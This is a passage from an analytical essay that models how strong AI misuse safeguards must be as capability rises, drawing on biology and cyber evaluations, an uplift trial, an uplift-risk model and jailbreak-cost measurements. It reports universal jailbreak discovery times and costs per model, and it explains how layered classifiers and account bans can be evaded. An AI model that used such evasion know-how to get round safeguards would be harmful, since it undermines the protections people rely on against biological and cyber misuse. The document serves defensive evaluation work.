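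Naam's data concern ordinary research, not attacks, but real intrusions are messy too. If he is right, a limit set in hours would be reached too early, and the developer would replace a safeguard that was still adequate, which is a tolerable error. A worse problem for biological misuse is that the tasks are about software, and a model can get much better at them without giving better laboratory advice.

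### Tests of dangerous skills

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index is much more directly related to the harm. Its single score combines several tests relevant to biological weapons, from solving laboratory problems to writing code for lab machinery. SecureBio acknowledges that some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more of the questions. This is a serious fault in a measure used to set a capability limit, because improving the safeguards lowers the score.

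One way to correct for refusals is to leave refused questions out of the score. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 36 right. Its raw score is 36 per cent, and its corrected score is 60 per cent. The correction works if the refused questions are like the others, but a model is most likely to refuse the dangerous ones, which are the ones that matter. Testing a version of the model without safeguards avoids this problem.

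On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus work, GPT-6.2 Astra's corrected score was about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. It did equally well on a revised test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. Scores still have some room to rise above 61 per cent, but there is less room on other tests. On the UK AI Security Institute's questions about failed biology experiments, experts scored 44 per cent, and the best models of 2025 scored almost 90 per cent higher, or roughly 83 out of 100.

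Evaluators can avoid a fixed ceiling by scoring a model against real work. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an AI agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers. GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across the tasks, in some cases beating the published tool.

Cyberattacks are easier to test, because an evaluator can have the model carry one out. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, networks of computers set up as practice targets. One of its ranges hides nine short pieces of text, called flags, and a model must complete part of an attack to reach each one. In the Institute's results up to October 2025, models increasingly got the easiest of the first three flags but seldom got the other two. OpenAI's decision to place Astra in its Critical tier indicates that newer models are much stronger. The Institute also has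 a network range with 32 steps, which is long enough to distinguish between models that would all get perfect scores on a short exercise.

People can interpret a model's result on a cyber range without knowing anything about benchmarks. Reaching step 20 is more worrying than reaching step 10 because the attacker is further into the network. The steps aren't equally hard, though, so a model that goes from step 10 to step 20 has not necessarily improved twice as much as one that goes from step 10 to step 15.

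Biology has no such exercise. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND adds that nobody can test the whole process, because that would require someone to build a bioweapon.

### The laboratory trial

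The closest substitute is an uplift trial with harmless materials. Researchers give one group of people an AI model, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial to date in a physical laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, researchers brought 153 novices to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

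The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measure a quantity of RNA. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of materials that included many they didn't need. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

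The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three middle tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

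The interval is that wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a companion study in which experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. With only nine successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is too little evidence to prove that AI doesn't help beginners, though some people cite the trial as proof.

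The individual tasks are more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and in 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group.

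After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less trust than the registered one because they chose it afterwards. The upper end of the interval is the most useful part for setting a capability limit, since it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not multiply an ordinary beginner's chance of success on such a task by much more than 2.6.

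The participants were not determined attackers, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also left out some difficulties an attacker would face. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to obtain materials or carry one project through, since they did the tasks separately.

### How a model can beat the experts and barely help a beginner

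Before the trial, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026). Trials that test only written work also find large effects. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. If 20 per cent of people could do it unaided, 54 per cent could do it with AI. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* examines another study, in which novices answered about 5 per cent of biology questions correctly without AI and 17 per cent with it. The post notes that 17 per cent is still a poor score, even though it is about three times the unaided one.

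Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions. Describing a failed experiment in the right terms is much of the work of solving it, and beginners often can't do that. They are also worse at noticing a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. The test questions can also be too tidy, so OpenAI built a benchmark of 100 tasks on raw experimental data, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

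Some of the failures were the models' fault rather than the result of poor lab technique, so better models could help novices more, and high test scores may not remain a false alarm. For the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set, which they could do at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, or 21 per cent, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the handwork. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations, and reports that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong fragments. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the wrong method of assembly. That left 29 who could have succeeded,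 and the 12 who did are 41 per cent of them.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, but it can't replace the trial. As they point out, some of the people who used the wrong fragments might have failed at the lab work anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the cell culture task. The Institute has published few details, and keen participants may both use the model more and work more carefully, so its finding is hard to interpret.

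Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. The most direct measure of biological uplift therefore describes models more than a year old, while the test scores are up to date but have an uncertain connection to harm. A sensible approach would be to calibrate the tests against the trials, then use the tests between trials. So far there is only one sizeable trial to calibrate with, and a single data point can't show whether uplift rises slowly with test scores or jumps once the advice is good enough.

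### Capability has many dimensions

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and did a little better on a test about human pathogens. It scored lower on molecular biology, highly specialised biological knowledge and evading DNA screening (69.8 per cent against 72.8). So it is hard to say which model is more capable. A critic could argue that a capability limit makes no sense, because capability consists of many separate scores and there is no single scale on which to mark a limit.

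The critic is right about comparing hacking with biology, so each kind of harm needs its own scale. But even a single harm can depend on several skills. Suppose evaluators have found a classifier adequate for a model that scores 58 on virology and 70 on molecular biology. If risk never falls when a score rises, the classifier is also adequate for a model that scores 50 and 65. A model that scores 61 and 66 is stronger in virology but weaker in molecular biology, so the earlier finding doesn't show whether the classifier is adequate for it. The developer has to test again or assume that the model has passed the limit.

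With two skills, then, the limit is a boundary on a map, and evaluators know only a few points on either side of it. They can still report it honestly, either as a range, such as "between the levels of these two models", or as an indisputable test result, such as finishing a particular cyber range. A capability range lets evaluators see models approaching the limit, while a named result is easier to check but may come without warning. The limits in the last column below are invented to show the form.

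| Harm | Scale | How a limit might read |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners make a known pathogen | Uplift trials, with troubleshooting tests in between | Adequate while AI raises success on a typical laboratory task by less than 2 to 3 times |
| Experts design a new pathogen | Design and modelling tasks for AI agents | Adequate up to a level between those of two named models |
| Intruders take over a company's network | Steps completed in a cyber range | Adequate until the unsafeguarded model finishes all 32 steps without help |

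A general index is useful alongside separate scales, which can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. If a new model's score jumps on the Epoch index while its virology score stays flat, the developer may have kept virology out of the training data, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw out the ability. The developer should find out which before releasing the model.

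## A model that turns capability into risk

A score on a capability scale doesn't by itself measure risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues this about hacking, where some skills lead to far more harm than others. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for checking whether an AI model has passed a threshold and then switching on the listed safeguards, without finding out how much risk those safeguards remove. As a result, the developers can't show that the safeguards are sufficient.

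To identify a capability limit, an analyst needs R(x), the curve of risk against capability. The most useful starting point is the uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which a hypothetical developer uses to convert tests of its safeguards into an estimate of expected harm per year. The calculation covers one AI model at a time, so the analyst then has to add capability as a variable.

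### Time, patience and evasion

The uplift model describes a harmful project by how long it takes. Most people who start one give up before they finish. AI help shortens the project, so more of them finish. A safeguard lengthens it again, because people have to spend time getting past refusals and filters.

Clymer and colleagues have novices in mind, people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count it as an attempt when such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The inputs are:

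- a, the expected number of attempts per year;
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt, in deaths or in money;
- T, the time a person will invest before giving up, which varies between people and so has a probability distribution, with density f(t);
- p_none(t), the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds if the developer does not release the AI model;
- p_pre(t), the same chance if the developer releases the unsafeguarded model;
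- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them;
- E(r), the total time a person needs to get r requests past the safeguards, which also varies between people.

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t). They use tests of dangerous capability to estimate p_pre(t) and Q, and the developer gets E(r) by paying people to attack the safeguards. Four equations connect the inputs:

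U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

R_none is the yearly risk without the AI model, and R_post is the yearly risk with the safeguarded model. Their difference, U, is the marginal risk. Each integral calculates the average attempt's chance of success by weighting the chance of success at each length of time by the share of people who invest that long. Multiplying this average by a gives successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives expected damage per year.

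The May 2025 paper has p_pre where the second equation above has p_none. The p_pre must be a slip, because it would make R_none the risk from the unsafeguarded model, and U the risk with safeguards minus the risk without them. Since safeguards only add time, U could never be positive, and every AI model would appear to reduce risk or leave it unchanged.

The fourth equation accounts for the safeguard. Suppose a project needs answers to 300 requests, and a person making 3 a day with the unsafeguarded model finishes in 300/3 = 100 days with a 20 per cent chance of success. If rewording and new accounts add two days to every request, E(300) is 600 days, and the person needs 700 days to reach the same 20 per cent. But if they can find a universal jailbreak in 30 days, and it works on every request, E(300) is 30 days and they need only 130. A developer who knew only what share of harmful requests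 its filter blocks could not tell these two situations apart.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It has six assumptions, and they concede that some of them are false:

1. Nobody causes large-scale harm this way in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year stays the same, and attempts are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
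4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. People make the same requests in the same order with safeguards as without them, and just spend longer getting answers.
6. People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

They argue that a developer can make each assumption conservative, by choosing inputs that overstate the risk rather than understate it.

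The model's most important assumption is probably that AI affects risk only through time. A more capable AI model might also make an attack more damaging, which would raise D, or let someone do something they could not have done in any amount of time. It might also tempt people who would never have started, which would raise a and break the assumption that the number of attempts is constant. Murray and colleagues found reasons to expect all of these effects in hacking. They built nine risk models of different cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. No single factor explained most of the increase in risk from AI, so an analyst who let AI change only the chance of success would miss a good part of the increase.

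The independence assumption fails as soon as somebody posts a jailbreak online, because that cuts E(r) for everyone. The two-week minimum is reasonable for growing a virus but less so for some cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm. The two assumptions about requests matter less, but a person who finds evasion slow would sensibly save it for questions that textbooks can't answer, and evasion would then take less effort than the developer estimates.

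### When a universal jailbreak appears

Because E(r) can drop sharply and suddenly, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case. Novices start their projects at random times and progress at the slow pace the safeguards impose. On a chosen date, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Each novice then moves to the faster, unsafeguarded curve, starting at the point that matches their chance of success on that date. The researchers ran the simulation many times and added up the successes.

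In the researchers' example run, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer has promised to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing such a danger, so it acts in time. The researchers chose the inputs for illustration, so the three months are not evidence about real attackers. Some delay is still reasonable to expect, because a project that takes many months can't be finished on the day a jailbreak comes out.

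The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. That is doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak would reach the people most interested in using it. As Clymer and colleagues say, one month is also too slow if someone could do the harm within days.

### Adding capability

The AI Security Institute warns in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the paper, that developers may have to keep revisiting their assumptions as AI capabilities change. An analyst looking for a capability limit can account for such changes in advance by making p_pre depend on capability. The example below shows how, using only invented numbers.

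Suppose people make 100 attempts a year at a harmful project that takes M months of work, and an attempt succeeds if and only if the person works that long. The integral then reduces to the share of people willing to work for at least M months. If their patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 months, that share is exp(−M/3), which is 37 per cent for 3 months, 14 per cent for 6 months and 2 per cent for a year.

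The risk standard allows at most 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. (Because the standard counts successes, D drops out.) The safeguard is adequate as long as

100 × exp(−M/3) ≤ 0.1

which requires M to be at least 3 × ln(1000), or 20.7 months. Call this the required effort. It depends on the attackers and the standard, and not on how capable the AI model is.

Without AI the project takes 80 months. So few people would persist for that long that the expected number of successes is less than one in a billion years, and the absolute and marginal standards come to the same thing. Now let each step of capability halve the project, to 40 months at step 1, 20 at step 2 and so on. If evading the safeguard costs E months in total, the effort needed at step x is 80/2^x + E. Setting this equal to 20.7 gives the capability limit:

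L = log2(80 / (20.7 − E))

With no safeguard, the limit is 1.95 steps. A safeguard that takes 6 months to evade raises it to 2.44, and one that takes 15 months raises it to 3.81. The table gives the expected successes per year.

| Capability step | Months of work on the project | No safeguard | 6 months to evade | 15 months to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
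| 2 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 43 | 5.9 | 0.29 |

Each extra month of effort needed to evade a safeguard raises its capability limit more when the safeguard is already strong. The first 6 months raise the limit by half a step, the next 9 by nearly a step and a half, and 3 more by over a full step, to 4.88. This is because a strong safeguard reaches its limit only when the AI model is so capable that little of the original project remains, and by then evading the safeguard makes up most of the effort.

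Once E exceeds 20.7 months, the safeguard has no capability limit. Even if the AI model did the whole project in an afternoon, the attacker would still have to spend more than the required effort getting it to cooperate. A safeguard that takes ten hours to evade, about 0.06 of a working month, raises the limit by 0.004 of a step. It may deter people who are just curious, but the developer might as well leave it out of the calculation.

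The results so far assume that evasion stays equally hard as AI improves, which is a generous assumption. People can use a capable AI model to search for jailbreaks, including jailbreaks of another company's model. If the time needed for evasion also halves with each step, the limit of the 15-month safeguard falls from 3.81 to 2.20, barely above the limit with no safeguard. Even a 10 per cent fall per step lowers it to 3.03. With the same 10 per cent fall, a safeguard that initially takes 25 months to evade reaches its limit at about 4.1, whereas it would have no limit if the evasion time stayed constant. A developer who claims that a safeguard will be good enough for any future AI model therefore needs evidence about how the evasion time will change.

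### How long a broken safeguard can wait

With the same invented numbers, the time it takes for risk to exceed the standard after a universal jailbreak depends on capability. If people partway through the project keep the share they have finished when the jailbreak appears, the risk under the 15-month safeguard exceeds the standard about 17 months later at step 2, about one month later at step 3, and immediately at step 3.5. Before the jailbreak, the safeguard was comfortably adequate even at step 3.5, with 0.064 expected successes a year. The delay shrinks because people using a stronger AI model have less work left when the safeguard stops slowing them down.

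So a developer who needs a month to respond can rely on this safeguard only up to about 3.0, not 3.81, and the limit is lower still for one who needs three months. The promise to react quickly is part of the safeguard, so the two should be assessed together.

### Work that no AI model can shorten

The example also assumes that AI can keep halving the project indefinitely, which is probably untrue for some harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological attack as a chain of stages from planning to delivery. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If AI doubles someone's chance of planning well from 50 to 100 per cent, but the physical stages together still have only a 2 per cent chance of success, the overall chance rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

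They add that multiplying can also make the risk look too small. An attacker may have several ways through a stage and need only one to work. With three independent routes that each succeed 10 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. An analyst who considered only one route would put it at 10 per cent.

In the invented example, suppose 12 of the 80 months are laboratory work that AI can't speed up, and the other 68 keep halving. The limit without a safeguard rises from 1.95 to 2.96, and the limit of the 6-month safeguard rises from 2.44 to 4.64. The 15-month safeguard no longer has a limit, because 12 and 15 add up to more than 20.7. The same is true of any safeguard that takes at least 8.7 months to evade.

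The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices little help with the full set of tasks, is compatible with a floor of this kind. No one knows how high the floor is, and laboratory automation could lower it. Hacking may have almost no floor, because an AI agent can both plan an attack and carry it out.

### Does a smooth curve have a limit?

With the 15-month safeguard, risk in this example rises smoothly from 0.087 successes a year at step 3.7 to 0.113 at step 3.9. A critic may therefore ask what is special about step 3.81.

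The threshold comes from the standard, not from anything special about the AI model at that level. If the people responsible accept at most one success a decade, there is a capability level above which the safeguard allows more than that, however gradually the curve rises. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour makes sense even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. The objection is another reason to publish the whole curve, which also shows how much the risk grows just beyond the limit. Because the curve is smooth, misjudging an AI model's capability by a tenth of a step near 3.81 changes the estimated risk by only about 13 per cent, which is small compared with the other errors.

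Anterola and colleagues propose a natural threshold for hacking, based on a 32-step attack on the UK AI Security Institute's practice network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model from before 2026 had done so even once, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 tries and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that this threshold is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5 per cent, which somebody would have to defend.

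This is a good tripwire for auditors, but the line is more arbitrary than it looks. The success rate climbs steadily with the amount of text the AI model may produce, so a model that fails ten times out of ten may succeed with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), but that number is also a choice. To avoid acting on a single lucky run, they also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the exact interval they use, however, one success in ten tries already gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, so a single lucky run is still enough to meet the requirement.

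The tripwire also concerns the AI model alone, so it is a capability threshold and not the limit of any particular safeguard.

### How far the limit moves

The limits above have two decimal places, and the inputs don't justify even one. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Limit with no safeguard | Limit with 15 months to evade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 3.81 |
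| Twice as many attempts | 1.81 | 3.36 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 1.53 | 2.66 |
| Mean patience of 2 months instead of 3 | 2.53 | No limit |
| Mean patience of 4 months instead of 3 | 1.53 | 2.66 |
| Standard of 1 success a year instead of 0.1 | 2.53 | No limit |
| Unaided project of 160 months instead of 80 | 2.95 | 4.81 |
| One attempt in 100 by someone with a mean patience of 24 months | 0.53 | 0.99 |

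The number of attempts is hard to estimate, but its effect is limited because it enters the model through a logarithm. Ten times as many attempts lower the limit without a safeguard by less than half a step, the same as one extra month of average patience. The limit with the strong safeguard is more sensitive to every input. The safeguard's required effort and evasion effort are both large and close together, so a modest change in either makes a big difference to the gap between them. An error of 2 months in measuring the evasion effort would put this limit anywhere from 3.37 to 4.43.

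In the last row, one attempt in a hundred is replaced with one by somebody far more patient. This raises the average patience only from 3 months to 3.2, but it raises the required effort from 20.7 months to 55, and the 15-month safeguard now fails at step 0.99. Hardly anyone in the original example would have reached the end, so nearly all the risk comes from the few most determined people. An expert survey about typical attackers would miss them, and there are too few known cases to measure their patience.

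If a cautious developer raises every uncertain input a little, the margins add up. Doubling the attempts and setting mean patience to 4 months lowers the strong safeguard's limit from 3.81 to 2.38. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. It is better to add margin where the uncertainty is greatest, which in this example is the most patient attackers, and to use best guesses elsewhere.

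Researchers who have tried this with real data report similar uncertainty. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the effect of AI on the factors in one of their risk models, discuss their differences and estimate again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about AI models that could solve harder benchmark tasks, the capability range in which a developer would look for the limit of a good safeguard. When Murray and colleagues used language models in place of the experts, the estimates of uplift for the quantities were mostly lower and expressed with more certainty. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

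Anterola and colleagues kept capability fixed at the level of Claude Mythos Preview and asked how far a developer would have to restrict access to stay within a standard. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and split it among ten types of attack, with assumed numbers of attempts, success rates and losses. They estimated that public access to such a model would add about $68 billion a year to the total. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access.

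That figure depends on an estimate of cybercrime with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the permitted access could be anywhere from about 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The split among attack types and the effect of access rules are the researchers' guesses. They count the harm from attackers but not the benefit of AI that helps defenders. Their $1 billion threshold comes from a California law about single incidents, while their total consists mostly of many small frauds. For these reasons, they are confident only that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. They give no figure for biology because they found too little evidence.

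Uncertainty on this scale is another reason to state a capability limit as a range between two AI models.

### Asking the experts instead

If most of the inputs are expert guesses, it may seem simpler to ask experts to estimate the risk itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that modelling contributes much of the information in nuclear engineering, but that for hacking, multiplying the number of attackers by their attempts, their success rate and the damage is less informative than asking experts what they expect.

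*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI paper, comes close to doing so. It asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would change if AI gave many more people the ability to write elite exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are in effect two points on R(x), one where few people have the ability and one where many do.

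The commenter is right if the question concerns one AI model with one set of safeguards. But setting a capability limit requires estimating the risk at many levels of capability, for every safeguard the developer might use. Experts would have to answer dozens of nearly identical questions, and few could say consistently how the risk at step 3 differs from the risk at step 3.5. With the uplift model, an analyst changes E and recalculates. The commenter also sees some value in having experts spell out their reasoning, since others can then check it.

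The two methods work best together. Experts can estimate the risk directly at one or two capability levels, and an analyst can adjust the uplift model to match those estimates before using it for the levels in between. If no sensible inputs make the model match, either the experts or the model must have left something out. A developer can do more about the effort evasion takes than about the attackers' patience or numbers, because it can pay skilled people to break its safeguards and time how long they take.

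## Refusal training and classifiers

When people use a model over the internet, refusal training and classifiers account for most of the effort needed to evade its safeguards. The developer's staff add the rest by looking for abuse afterwards, banning accounts, and fixing the classifiers when somebody gets through.

### From a request to a ban

When a user asks such a model for help with something dangerous, an input classifier screens the request before the model receives it. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If it starts to answer, an output classifier screens the text as the model writes it and can stop the response. The attacker has to get past all three, so a well-disguised request is little use if the answer still looks dangerous to the output classifier.

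The layers give less protection together when they make the same mistakes. If each of the three stops 90 per cent of harmful requests, one in a thousand gets through when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when any wording that fools one layer also fools the other two. A developer can find the real figure only by testing attacks against all three layers together.

Some of the protection comes after the conversation. Anthropic's 2025 plan for ASL-3 includes offline classifiers, more powerful than the real-time ones, that look for both successful and attempted jailbreaks. Staff can respond by banning accounts or retraining the real-time classifiers. The offline classifiers need stored conversations, and for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic required customers to accept 30 days of data retention. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive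 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the policy hurts the company with customers.

Account bans matter because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, which monitoring catches more easily than successful ones. For example, an attacker who needs 2,000 attempts and loses each account after 50 flagged requests needs 40 accounts.

### Timing skilled attackers

Developers have usually described a safeguard only by comparing it with the one on their previous model. In February 2025, the Safeguards Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to make such claims more rigorous. *Principles* proposed five principles, which together form a step-by-step plan for assessing a safeguard, and a template that developers can fill in. The team argued that clear problem statements and evaluations speed up progress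 in many parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards.

For a capability limit, the problem statement has to specify who the attackers are, what harm they intend and what counts as success. Organizations define success differently. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions in a domain. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AISI measures how often the model complies, but warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because the answers may be wrong or too technical for a beginner.

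AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to October 2025, gives the time an expert spent searching for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The newer system took about 40 times as much expert effort. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well on both systems, so the better safeguard only delayed the attacker. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

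Biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, and the 40-fold rise doesn't apply to others. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varied hugely with the developer, the type of request and whether the weights were open. The uplift model also needs the absolute time, which a ratio doesn't give. Forty times ten minutes is less than a working day, while forty times two days is about four months of work.

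Newer results are given in hours, and they are not encouraging for cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model family, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to its launch in July 2026. Some took only hours, though the testers had far more access to the system than ordinary users do.

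FAR.AI tried to measure what a much less skilled attacker would have to spend (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

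| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the search found nothing. FAR.AI and AISI tested different attackers on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. FAR.AI's attackers could only recombine known techniques, while AISI's were experts who could invent new ones and knew more about their target. In FAR.AI's own results, expert-guided attacks produced six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and nearly thirteen times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with half as many attempts. In December 2026, the safety startup Gray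 Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that nobody should read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, since not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He is right that a count of jailbreaks does not measure harm. But a price of a few hundred dollars is hard to dismiss, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own account, traces every weakness to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. An attacker who fails with one model will try another, so the strong safeguards on Fable 5 reduce total risk very little for any harm that Grok 4.5 is capable of assisting, and matter mainly for harm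 that only Fable 5 could assist.

### What a fast repair is worth

A safeguard that experts can beat in six hours adds little if the jailbreak keeps working until the project ends. In the invented example of the previous section, it would raise the capability limit by less than 0.003 of a step. But if the developer notices the jailbreak and retrains the classifier, or bans the account, the attacker has to look for another.

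Suppose an attacker needs d working hours to find a jailbreak and can use it for w hours before a repair or a ban ends it. The attacker then spends d hours searching for every w hours of help, so the project takes 1 + d/w times as long. Since one step of capability halves the time the project takes, the safeguard raises the capability limit by log2(1 + d/w) steps. The last column of the table is for a jailbreak that is 40 times as hard to find.

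| How long each jailbreak works | Rise in the limit if finding one takes 6 hours | Rise in the limit if finding one takes 240 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 0.05 steps | 1.32 steps |
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.20 steps | 2.81 steps |
| A working day (8 hours) | 0.81 steps | 4.95 steps |

Cutting the life of a jailbreak from a month to a day gains the developer three quarters of a step when jailbreaks are easy to find and 3.6 steps when they are hard to find. Fast repair therefore multiplies the classifier's existing strength but cannot substitute for a strong classifier.

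In the earlier example, a long enough fixed evasion time could remove the capability limit altogether. Repairs can't remove it, because a more capable model finishes the project sooner, so the attacker needs fewer jailbreaks and the effort of evasion shrinks along with the work.

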